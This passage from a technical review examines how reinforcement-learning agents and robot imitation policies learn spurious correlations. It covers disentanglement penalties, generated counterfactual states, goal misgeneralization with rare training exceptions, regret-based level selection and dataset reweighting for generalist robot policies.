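which is zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Suppose an encoder has one latent feature for the version and another for the colour. This is the encoding we want, but because version and colour are correlated in the training data, the two features share 0.71 bits of information, and the penalty counts this against the encoder.

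A worse encoding avoids the penalty. Let one feature be the colour, and let the other record whether the colour is unusual for the version. Since 5% of blue bodies and 5% of green ones have an unusual colour, these two features are independent. A policy that uses only the colour feature picks the right behaviour in 95% of the training episodes and in 5% after the reversal. (The penalty would be zero, too, if the colour feature were replaced by the version, but not for the plain pair of version and colour.)

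CMID stands for Conditional Mutual Information for Disentanglement. It penalises the information that two features share beyond what a third variable $Z$ already provides:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}\right].$$

For each latent feature, $Z$ consists of the feature's own value one step earlier and the action taken then. The version stays the same throughout an episode, so its previous value already determines its current one, and the colour gives no further information about it. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero even though version and colour are correlated, so the encoding we want carries no penalty.

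In theory, $Z$ should contain the feature's whole history and all past actions. Actions alone would not be enough because the agent chooses them using both features, so conditioning on an action can make otherwise independent features dependent. Dunion and colleagues found that one past step worked well and that two or three slowed learning.

One update of the encoder works as follows:

1. The encoder turns each image of a batch into 56 latent features.
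2. For each feature in turn, the program keeps its value and takes the other 55 from a different state. It picks this state from the five with the most similar $Z$.
3. A classifier learns to distinguish the real vectors from the recombined ones.
4. The encoder learns to produce real vectors that the classifier cannot distinguish from recombined ones.

SRDO and CMID both train a classifier on real and recombined rows. SRDO turns the classifier's output into sample weights, whereas CMID keeps the weights equal and changes the encoder.

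In this simplified case, the conditional penalty permits the right encoding but does not favour it over the worse one. Colour, and whether the colour is unusual, are also constant within an episode, so the worse encoding has zero conditional mutual information too. The case for CMID therefore rests on the experiments. On the cartpole task, a version with the plain penalty did worse than CMID both in training and after the reversal. In example images, some of CMID's latent features responded mainly to the length of the pole, while SVEA's mixed many parts of the image. The independence penalty also had some use, since TED improved on SVEA in six of the eight rows.

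CMID also performed better on colours outside the support of the training data. Across 216 colours on the cartpole task, its average return was 692, compared with 220 for SVEA. On the worst colour, CMID scored 379 and SVEA scored 166. CMID increased running time by 67%.

Reweighting could also remove the obstacle to plain penalties. With weights of 0.53 and 10, version and colour are independent in the weighted data, so a plain penalty would allow the encoding we want. The experiments do not combine reweighting with a plain penalty.

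### Generating the missing combinations

In the colour experiments, 5% of the episodes broke the correlation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) designed eight driving and manipulation tasks for *Seeing is not Believing* in which the correlation has no exceptions in training. In the block-lifting task, for example, a cube that starts on the left of the table is always green and one that starts on the right is always red. The test swaps the colours. The training data contains no red cubes on the left except in states where the arm has carried one across the table, so there are almost no counterexamples to upweight.

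Their method, RSC-SAC, creates such states. It picks one coordinate $i$ of a state $s$, such as the cube's colour, and replaces its value with that of another state $s_k$ from the batch. It chooses the state with the largest value of

$$\frac{(s^i-s_k^i)^2}{\|s^{-i}-s_k^{-i}\|^2},$$

where $s^{-i}$ stands for all the other coordinates. The chosen state thus differs as much as possible in coordinate $i$ and as little as possible in everything else.

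Suppose positions run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, green is coded as 0 and red as 1, and a green cube is at −0.1. A red cube at 0.1 has a ratio of $1/0.2^2=25$, a red cube at 0.8 has a ratio of 1.2, and any other green cube has a ratio of 0. The program copies the colour of the cube at 0.1 and gets a red cube at −0.1, a combination that is missing from the data.

The agent also needs to know what would happen next in this new state. RSC-SAC trains a model to predict the next state and the reward, together with a causal graph that records which inputs affect which outputs. A penalty on the number of links removes unnecessary ones. If the graph has no link from colour to movement or reward, the model predicts that the red cube moves and earns rewards just as the green one did. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and generated steps. (A new implementation should train the model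 on unaltered steps. The pseudocode, read literally, compares the prediction for an altered state with what followed the original one.)

The scores below are test rewards after the change, as a fraction of what ordinary SAC earned in the training environment.

| Task | Rule in training | Change at test | SAC | Best of six other methods | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red on the right | Colours swapped | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
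| Wipe | Shape of the dirt predicts the side a cube is on | Sides swapped | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | Traffic swapped | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Car type | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | Speeds swapped | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | Opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | Low handle on a near door, high on a far one | High handle on a near door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
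| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | They cross on red | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Behaviour | The other driver speeds up | The other driver brakes | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

RSC-SAC scored highest on all eight tasks and lost little in the training environments, where it scored between 0.92 and 1.06. Methods that add random noise to the states did no better than SAC on most tasks, because small disturbances do not change a cube's colour from green to red. MoCoDA, which also recombines parts of states, scored only 0.46 on the lifting task, so recombination alone does not explain the result. But the researchers designed both the tasks and the method, and the tasks suit a method that exchanges single coordinates.

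The causal graph appears to matter. Without it, RSC-SAC's score on the behaviour task fell from 1.02 to 0.51. When states in the lifting task were altered without the graph, the generated movements mixed the colours but strayed outside the area where real cubes move. Results were good with a share of generated data anywhere from 20% to 70%. At 1%, the agent did no better than SAC after the change, and above 80% it did worse in both environments.

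The quality of generated data depends on the assumptions used to produce it. If position and colour were both binary and always matched, it would be impossible to tell from the data which of them affects the cube's movement, and a penalty on links might keep the wrong one. In the lifting task, position is a continuous number that predicts movement more precisely than colour can, which favours the right link. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that exchanging coordinates can also break a true physical relation and produce an impossible state. They tested on states of 12 to 110 numbers, and not on images, in which colour has no coordinate of its own to exchange.

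### How many exceptions an agent needs

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) varied the number of exceptions directly. They used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs to the right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels but was placed at random in the test levels. There, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a web page about another modified CoinRun, shows the same behaviour in hand-picked videos.

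The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. To account for luck, the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than they would have if it were invisible, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

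Ordinary training achieved this without sample weights. If one kind of level makes up 2% of the training set, giving both kinds equal total weight would require a weight of 25 for each rare level and 0.51 for each common one, which would reduce the effective sample size to 8% of the actual number. It is unclear whether reweighting would justify that reduction in CoinRun.

The placement of the exceptions matters as well as their number. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region across experiments. As the region grew, agents found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often, but they kept using the corner as a clue until the region was quite large. Cheese two squares from the corner breaks the perfect correlation, but running to the corner still brings the agent close to it. A randomly placed coin, by contrast,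 can be anywhere in the level, so running to the end often fails.

Another maze experiment tested which of two perfectly correlated features an agent prefers. In training, the goal was always a yellow diagonal line. At test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data did not determine which choice was right, and reweighting it could not have changed that.

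The CoinRun agents also show why weighting only the actor's loss, as SGFD's printed formula does, may not be enough. Their actor and critic learned different shortcuts from the same data. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic assigned high values to states near the end wall, with or without a coin in view. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running to the right in all 114 trials, although the critic valued the states just before the wall more highly than those beyond it.

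Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, in three grid mazes. In the first maze, cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the agent gets a reward for opening chests, which require keys. Most training levels have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy, but the exceptional levels have more keys than the agent can use.

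Ordinary training on randomly sampled levels needed exceptions in about 10% of the levels in the corner and chest mazes, and in about 1% in the dish maze. With fewer exceptions, the agents performed well in the usual levels and poorly in the exceptional ones. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish maze.

A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues explains why rare exceptions may have no effect. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels breaks the correlation. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may produce this policy. With exceptions in 1% of the levels, the policy loses at most 0.01. Giving those levels half of the total weight raises the maximum loss to 0.5, which would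 make the policy's failures much harder to miss in training.

The researchers tested a related remedy that selects levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return of the current policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V$ the expected return. The program keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains on them more often. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so exceptional levels accumulate in the store. Unlike decorrelating weights, this needs no list of features. It also brings new experience, because the agent plays each selected level again instead of learning from the same recorded steps.

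In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels were exceptions, while ordinary training needed 10%. The most advanced version also makes random edits to the stored levels. With exact regret values from a program that solves each maze, it worked in all three mazes at every share of exceptions above zero, down to one level in 100,000. When the edits could turn a usual level into an exception, it worked in some cases even with no exceptions in the original data.

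Exact regret is rarely available, so the practical estimate replaces the best possible return in a level with the highest return the agent has achieved there. In the chest maze, agents seldom did well in the exceptional levels by chance, so the estimated regret was too low. With this estimate, the version with edits did worse than ordinary training. The method also requires a correct reward in the exceptional levels and a simulator that can produce them.

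The results do not support a single threshold for the share of exceptions needed. Exceptions in 2% of the levels helped greatly in CoinRun, and 1% was enough in the dish maze, but SVEA did badly on the cartpole task with 5%. The tasks differ in how easy the shortcut is to learn, how much return it loses and how long the agent trains. The absolute number of exceptions probably matters too. A 2% share is 2,000 of 100,000 generated levels, but only ten of 500 recorded episodes.

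### Correlations that the agent's behaviour creates

In all these experiments, the designer chose the correlation and it stayed the same throughout training. An agent's own routine can also create a correlation, as in the corridor with a key and a door. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

The main example is a maze with two goals. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal that determines which goal gives a reward of 1 and which gives a penalty of 1. The agent can remember the signal, but once trained, it takes the upper route after green and the lower route after purple, so its position reveals the signal and it no longer needs to remember it. At test, a patch of ice in the middle pushes the agent from one route to the other, and an agent that relies on its position then goes to the wrong goal.

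Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from fresh data, first improved in the icy maze and then got worse as they settled on their routes. Suau and colleagues measured how much the signal affected the choice of action in each position. Near the end of the upper route, the effect was strong after 10,000 steps but had disappeared by 100,000. The agents had learned the right rule and then lost it because they could do well on their recent data without it.

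Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a replay buffer, kept performing well in the icy maze and in two other gridworlds. PPO and DQN differ in many ways, so comparing buffer sizes gives better evidence that old data helped. DQN generalised with a buffer of 100,000 steps, but its performance in the icy maze fell with a buffer of 10,000. The agent stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer had lost all its exploratory data by step 30,000, while the large one kept it until at least step 100,000.

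Wider exploration also helped. DQN generalised even with the small buffer if it continued to take a random action 10% of the time. PPO kept its performance in the icy maze when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The same noise did not help enough in the corridor, probably because random steps rarely take the agent to the door without the key.

Sample weights computed at one stage of training can be wrong at a later one. Suppose both signals are equally common, and the agent takes the usual route for its signal 80% of the time. Signal and route then have a correlation of 0.6, and the correct weights are 0.625 for samples with the usual route and 2.5 for the rest. If the agent later takes the usual route 99% of the time, the correlation rises to 0.98 and the correct weights become about 0.5 and 50. The old weights would leave a correlation of 0.92. The new weights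 would create a correlation of −0.98 if applied to data from the start of training, when signal and route were independent.

Methods that learn new weights for every batch, such as StableNet and SGFD, avoid most of this problem, but they still need the rare combinations to be in the batch. If 1% of the states in the buffer come from the unusual routes, about 28% of random batches of 128 contain no such states. In another of the gridworlds, the trained agent never leaves the top row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in and fails when an obstacle forces it into the bottom one. Without exploration or older data, no batch contains a state from the bottom row, so reweighting cannot help.

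## Correlations in robot demonstration data

Imitation learning, of which behaviour cloning is the simplest form, trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. These usually come from a person steering the robot by remote control. The robot doesn't explore during training, so the policy never encounters feature combinations missing from the recordings.

Recording demonstrations is slow, so researchers often pool datasets from many laboratories. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), the largest open collection, combines more than 60 datasets, which together contain over two million episodes. Policies trained on such pools are known as generalist policies. They receive camera images and a written instruction, and are meant to carry out many tasks. But each laboratory has its own rooms, camera positions and tasks, so the look of an image is correlated with the task in the pooled data.

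For example, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three generalist policies in a simulated scene to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of OXE's sub-datasets. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

### Diversity and separation

To measure how varied a sub-dataset is, Xing and colleagues turn the first image of each episode into a vector of length 1, using two pretrained vision networks. The diversity of a sub-dataset $D$ is

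$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\big]},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of two random episodes and a larger $t$ means that images must be closer to count as similar. If a sub-dataset had ten equally common scenes, clearly different from each other but each always looking the same, its diversity at $t=20$ would be about 10. The measure is thus roughly a count of distinct scenes. For the separation between sub-datasets, the researchers take the inverse of the average similarity between images from different ones.

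They applied both measures to 27 sub-datasets of OXE and to general image collections such as ImageNet. The robot data was far less diverse than the image collections. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, was less diverse than them by several orders of magnitude. Images from different sub-datasets were never very far apart, since most robots work at indoor tables, but they were rarely close enough to overlap. Instructions also overlapped little. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets had any task in common. Some of this separation may come from differences in wording, because the text vectors of different sub-datasets were fairly close together.

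### How pooling creates the correlation

These measurements cover images and instructions separately. To connect them, Xing and colleagues analyse a pool of two equally large sub-datasets. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ the camera view, and suppose the two are independent within each sub-dataset. The researchers measure dependence in the pool by the normalised mutual information,

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

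where the entropy $H$ measures variety in bits: 1 bit for two equally likely values, 3 bits for eight.

If the sub-datasets have no task and no view in common, either feature reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from. Task and view therefore share exactly 1 bit of information. Each feature's entropy in the pool is its average entropy within the sub-datasets plus 1 bit, which gives

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

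$C$ is 0 and the dependence is complete when each sub-dataset has one task and one view. When each has eight tasks and eight views, $C$ is 12 and the normalised value drops to 0.25.

The shared bit remains despite the extra variety, because the view still reveals the sub-dataset, but it becomes a smaller part of the total. A policy can still benefit. With eight tasks recorded from each view, the view alone is no longer enough to choose the action, so the policy has to use the instruction to fit the training data.

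For sub-datasets that overlap, the researchers derive an upper limit,

$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-K}{C+4-K},$$

where $K$ adds up the probabilities that the two sub-datasets give to their common tasks and views. It reaches 4 when all tasks and views are common to both, and the limit is then zero. However, the proof works only if both sub-datasets give each common value the same probability. Suppose one contains 90% cups and 10% bowls, with 90% of its episodes filmed from the left, and the other has the reverse proportions. Everything overlaps, so the limit is zero, but object and view have a correlation of 0.64 in the pool and a normalised mutual information of 0.32. Overlap alone does not prevent a spurious correlation.

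Xing and colleagues also suggest why policies rely on images more than on instructions. As in the grasping example, a linear model initially weights each feature in proportion to its covariance with the target, which grows with the feature's scale. Sub-datasets in OXE differ more in their images than in their instructions, so the images would have more influence early in training.

### When no weighting can separate view and task

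In the example with cups and bowls, sample weights can remove the correlation because all four combinations occur. The common combinations need a weight of 0.61 and the rare ones 2.78. Reweighting can't remove the correlation between most pairs of sub-datasets in OXE, because they have no task in common.

As with mass and height in the grasping data, positive weights can make task and view independent only if every combination occurs. Two sub-datasets that each contain all combinations of their own tasks and views together meet this condition in only three cases: they have the same tasks, they have the same views, or one contains all the tasks and views of the other. If each has a task and a view that the other lacks, some combinations are missing, and making task and view independent would require discarding data, such as all of one laboratory's episodes.

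Features can also be correlated within a single sub-dataset. In one from Berkeley, the background changed over time as people moved about, and the task changed along with the background. In another, from Carnegie Mellon University, each scene had its own tasks. Labelling the data by laboratory would not reveal either correlation.

### Tests with a known correlation

Xing and colleagues tested their account in LIBERO, a simulator, using tasks in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. Each task was defined by the bowl's starting position and a matching instruction. They recorded 200 demonstrations per task, pairing one set of positions with one range of camera angles and a second set with a different range. They trained two policies from scratch, one of which received no instructions, and fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a generalist policy already trained on large robot datasets. They then tested the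 policies with the pairings swapped.

All three policies failed completely in the swapped tests when the camera ranges were narrow and far apart. As the ranges became wider or closer together, the policies first stopped doing the wrong task, then sometimes succeeded at the right one. More bowl positions per sub-dataset also helped, except for the policy without instructions. The researchers chose the camera angles to capture the change from failure to success, so the results show the direction of the effect but not its usual size.

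More variety lowered success when it was tied to the task. In one experiment, the researchers increased the number of camera views from two to ten by giving each task its own view, and success in the swapped tests fell to zero. If each of the original views covered five of the ten tasks, this change raised the mutual information between view and task from 1 bit to 3.3 bits.

The experiment was then repeated on a real arm. One camera recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, and a second camera recorded 20 with a snack bag. Both bags were on the table each time. After fine-tuning on this data, $\pi_0$ often picked the bag paired with the camera view in training instead of the one named in the instruction. People watched the videos and scored each trial from 0 (an attempt to follow the instruction) to 1 (a clear shortcut).

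| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one view each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object recorded from both views | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other view | 0.15 | 55% |

With ten trials in each of the two swapped conditions, these rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. These are enough trials to conclude that the third object helped, but too few to rank the two remedies.

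Even with the third object added, the training data contained no tissue bag from the second camera and no snack bag from the first, so no useful weighting could have made task and view independent. The mutual information between task and view, in bits, equals the proportion of the total weight on the two original objects. Weights could bring it close to zero only by nearly ignoring the objects in the test. The third object helped instead by giving each view a second instruction, so the policy had to read the instruction to choose the right action.

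The researchers filled the gaps directly with generated images. They used ZeroNVS, a model that redraws a scene from a new angle, to recreate every image from the other camera's position. In a separate experiment, they swapped the objects. In the original data, a banana was always filmed from the left on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon was always filmed from the right without one. A program cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted the other object in the same place, so that the recorded arm movement still fitted. It also put the original object elsewhere as a distraction. On the real arm, this lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. The researchers have not tested either method on a collection as large as OXE, where flaws in the generated images and the computation needed to make them could matter more.

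### Weights for mixing datasets

Reweighting is common in robot learning, but its usual purpose is to favour useful data. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, learn one weight for each sub-dataset, or domain. They first train a reference policy on the whole pool. Then they train a second policy while the weights $\alpha_i$ shift towards the domains where it lags furthest behind the reference:

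$$\min_\theta\max_\alpha\sum_i\alpha_i\big[L_i(\pi_\theta)-L_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Here $L_i$ is the imitation loss on domain $i$, and the difference in brackets is the excess loss. Subtracting the reference loss keeps the method from favouring noisy data. If a domain's demonstrations are so erratic that both policies have a loss of 0.90, the domain's excess loss is zero. A domain with losses of 0.60 and 0.50 has an excess loss of 0.10 and gains weight. The average weights then determine how often a final policy trains on each domain.

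On 11 datasets from OXE, Re-Mix cut the share of Kuka, a dataset that robots collected on their own, from 24.9% to 12.1% and raised the share of Toto from 3.4% to 16.3%. The researchers tested the resulting policies on two robot arms in their own laboratory, with unfamiliar objects, starting positions and movements. Before testing, they added 25 demonstrations from the laboratory for each of five tasks, three on one arm and two on the other. On average, Re-Mix outperformed sampling in proportion to dataset size by 38% and expert-chosen weights by 32%. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the data, success rates were 82.5% with Re-Mix, 52.5% with the expert weights and 37.5% with proportional sampling. Re-Mix's weights made no notable difference on the full Bridge dataset, which the researchers divided into 32 scenes.

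These are real gains in changed conditions, but the researchers did not measure correlations between features or design the weights to remove them. Xing and colleagues interpret the results as support for their theory, since Re-Mix reduced the share of fragmented datasets such as Kuka. Hejna and colleagues explain the results more simply, saying that Kuka's actions may be of lower quality and that Toto's unusual actions are hard to fit. In a simulated test with six human operators, Re-Mix more than doubled the share of data from one of the two best operators and nearly halved the share from one of the two worst, which suggests that data quality explains at least part of the results.

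Mixture weights are also poorly suited to decorrelation because they multiply every sample in a domain by the same number. If two features are independent within each of two domains, their covariance in the pool is

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(\bar u_1-\bar u_2)(\bar v_1-\bar v_2),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of one domain and the bars denote averages within the domains. Unless the domains agree on one of the averages, this is zero only at $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$. In the example with cups and bowls, weights for individual samples can remove the correlation, but mixture weights can do so only by discarding one domain. With more domains they could sometimes balance the features, but Re-Mix does not aim for this.

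Re-Mix requires two additional training runs on the full data. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) reduces this computation by learning the weights with a small policy of 15 million trainable parameters, then using those weights to train larger policies. It also adds a term that stops the weights from concentrating on a few domains. On 9,500 episodes from seven domains, average success rose from 68.4% with equal weights to 76.2% with ProMix. The paper's own version of Re-Mix reached 74.8%, and the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. The success rate in the worst domain rose from 51.4% to 68.5%.

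The paper lists success rates for five of the seven domains, and all five rose. If the overall averages count each domain equally, average success on the other two, table wiping and mug handling, must have fallen from about 80% to 75%. The tests used new tasks from the same seven domains, so they do not measure how well the policy works in a new environment.

### Selecting individual demonstrations

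*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selects data by its estimated effect on the trained policy. One version trains many policies on random subsets of the data and uses regression to estimate how much each part contributes. A faster version computes how the policy's final performance would change if a sample's weight changed slightly. Measuring success on a real robot for every subset would take too long, so DataMIL uses the imitation loss on a few separate demonstrations of the target task. In one simulated task, a policy trained on the selected tenth of the data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on all of it. Across 50 simulated tasks, DataMIL performed 10% better than the best earlier methods. It also selected OXE data for new tasks and robots on real hardware.

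Such a score can favour or counteract a shortcut, depending on the target demonstrations. If they all show the snack bag from the second camera, data that strengthens the link between view and object may lower the loss. If they include the swapped combinations, data that weakens the link should score higher. *CUPID* (2025) uses actual runs of the policy to estimate each demonstration's effect on the expected return, so it does not rely on the imitation loss. However, these runs would also have to include the changed conditions to expose a shortcut.

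Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, use the same statistic as Xing and colleagues for a different purpose. Their method, DemInf, estimates the mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$,

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S),$$

which is high when the actions are varied overall but predictable from the state. DemInf compresses states and actions into short vectors, estimates each demonstration's contribution from its nearest neighbours and removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations. This raised performance by 5 to 10% on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark, and also helped on real robots. It is a filter for the quality of demonstrations rather than a test of independence between features of the state.

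A filter such as DemInf could strengthen a shortcut. Suppose 95% of the demonstrations from one camera use the tissue bag and 5% use the snack bag, and the other camera has the reverse proportions. Suppose also that the state includes the image but not the instruction. The usual choice of object then contributes $\log_2(0.95/0.5)=0.93$ bits to the mutual information between state and action, and the unusual one contributes $\log_2(0.05/0.5)=-3.3$ bits. DemInf would remove the unusual demonstrations first, although they break the correlation. Including the instruction in the state would avoid this, because the action would then be predictable in every demonstration.

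*FACTR 2* (2026) weights moments within a demonstration. A small network estimates the force on the robot's joints from motor currents, and a program uses this estimate to divide each recording into free movement, the one second before contact, and contact. Training samples the last two phases more often, because mistakes in alignment and handling tend to occur there. On five tasks such as inserting parts and screwing on caps, with 250 demonstrations each, the policies made over 17% more progress than earlier methods that use force. Sampling more of the one second before contact gave an average score of 0.818, compared with 0.670 for sampling more of the contact phase alone. The policies became more precise on the training tasks, but the main experiments did not deliberately change the scene or measure correlations between features.

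### The cost of new combinations

No study seems to have compared reweighting with new data on the same robot at equal cost. The available figures come from different tests:

| Method | Extra cost | Success before and after | What changed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third object from both views | Demonstrations of two new combinations | 20% → 75% | Camera view swapped between objects |
| Generated views | One generated image per recorded image | 20% → 55% | Camera view swapped between objects |
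| ProMix | 11 hours on a graphics processor | 68.4% → 76.2% | New tasks in the same domains |

The 11 hours for ProMix exclude tuning and exceed the 8 hours needed to train the 50-million-parameter policy in this comparison. A 7-billion-parameter policy takes 96 hours to train, so the ProMix search is short by comparison, whereas a full-scale search in the style of Re-Mix would take 192 hours.

The number of demonstrations needed to fill every gap grows quickly with the number of tasks and views. If each of ten tasks has its own camera view, 90 of the 100 combinations are missing, and filling them at 20 demonstrations each takes 1,800. Recording one additional task from all ten views would take only 200. With two tasks, as in the experiment by Xing and colleagues, both approaches require two new combinations, so that experiment doesn't show whether one common task is enough for a larger pool.

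Weighting could reduce the number of new demonstrations the direct approach needs. Xing and colleagues had 20 demonstrations of each original combination. Adding five of each missing combination would give the same proportions as the grasping data, 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. Weights of 0.625 for the original combinations and 2.5 for the new ones would then make object and view independent. This would take ten new demonstrations instead of the 40 needed for equal numbers. However, the 50 demonstrations would have an effective sample size of only 32, and a test on the robot would be needed to find out whether five examples are enough to learn a grasp from a new angle.
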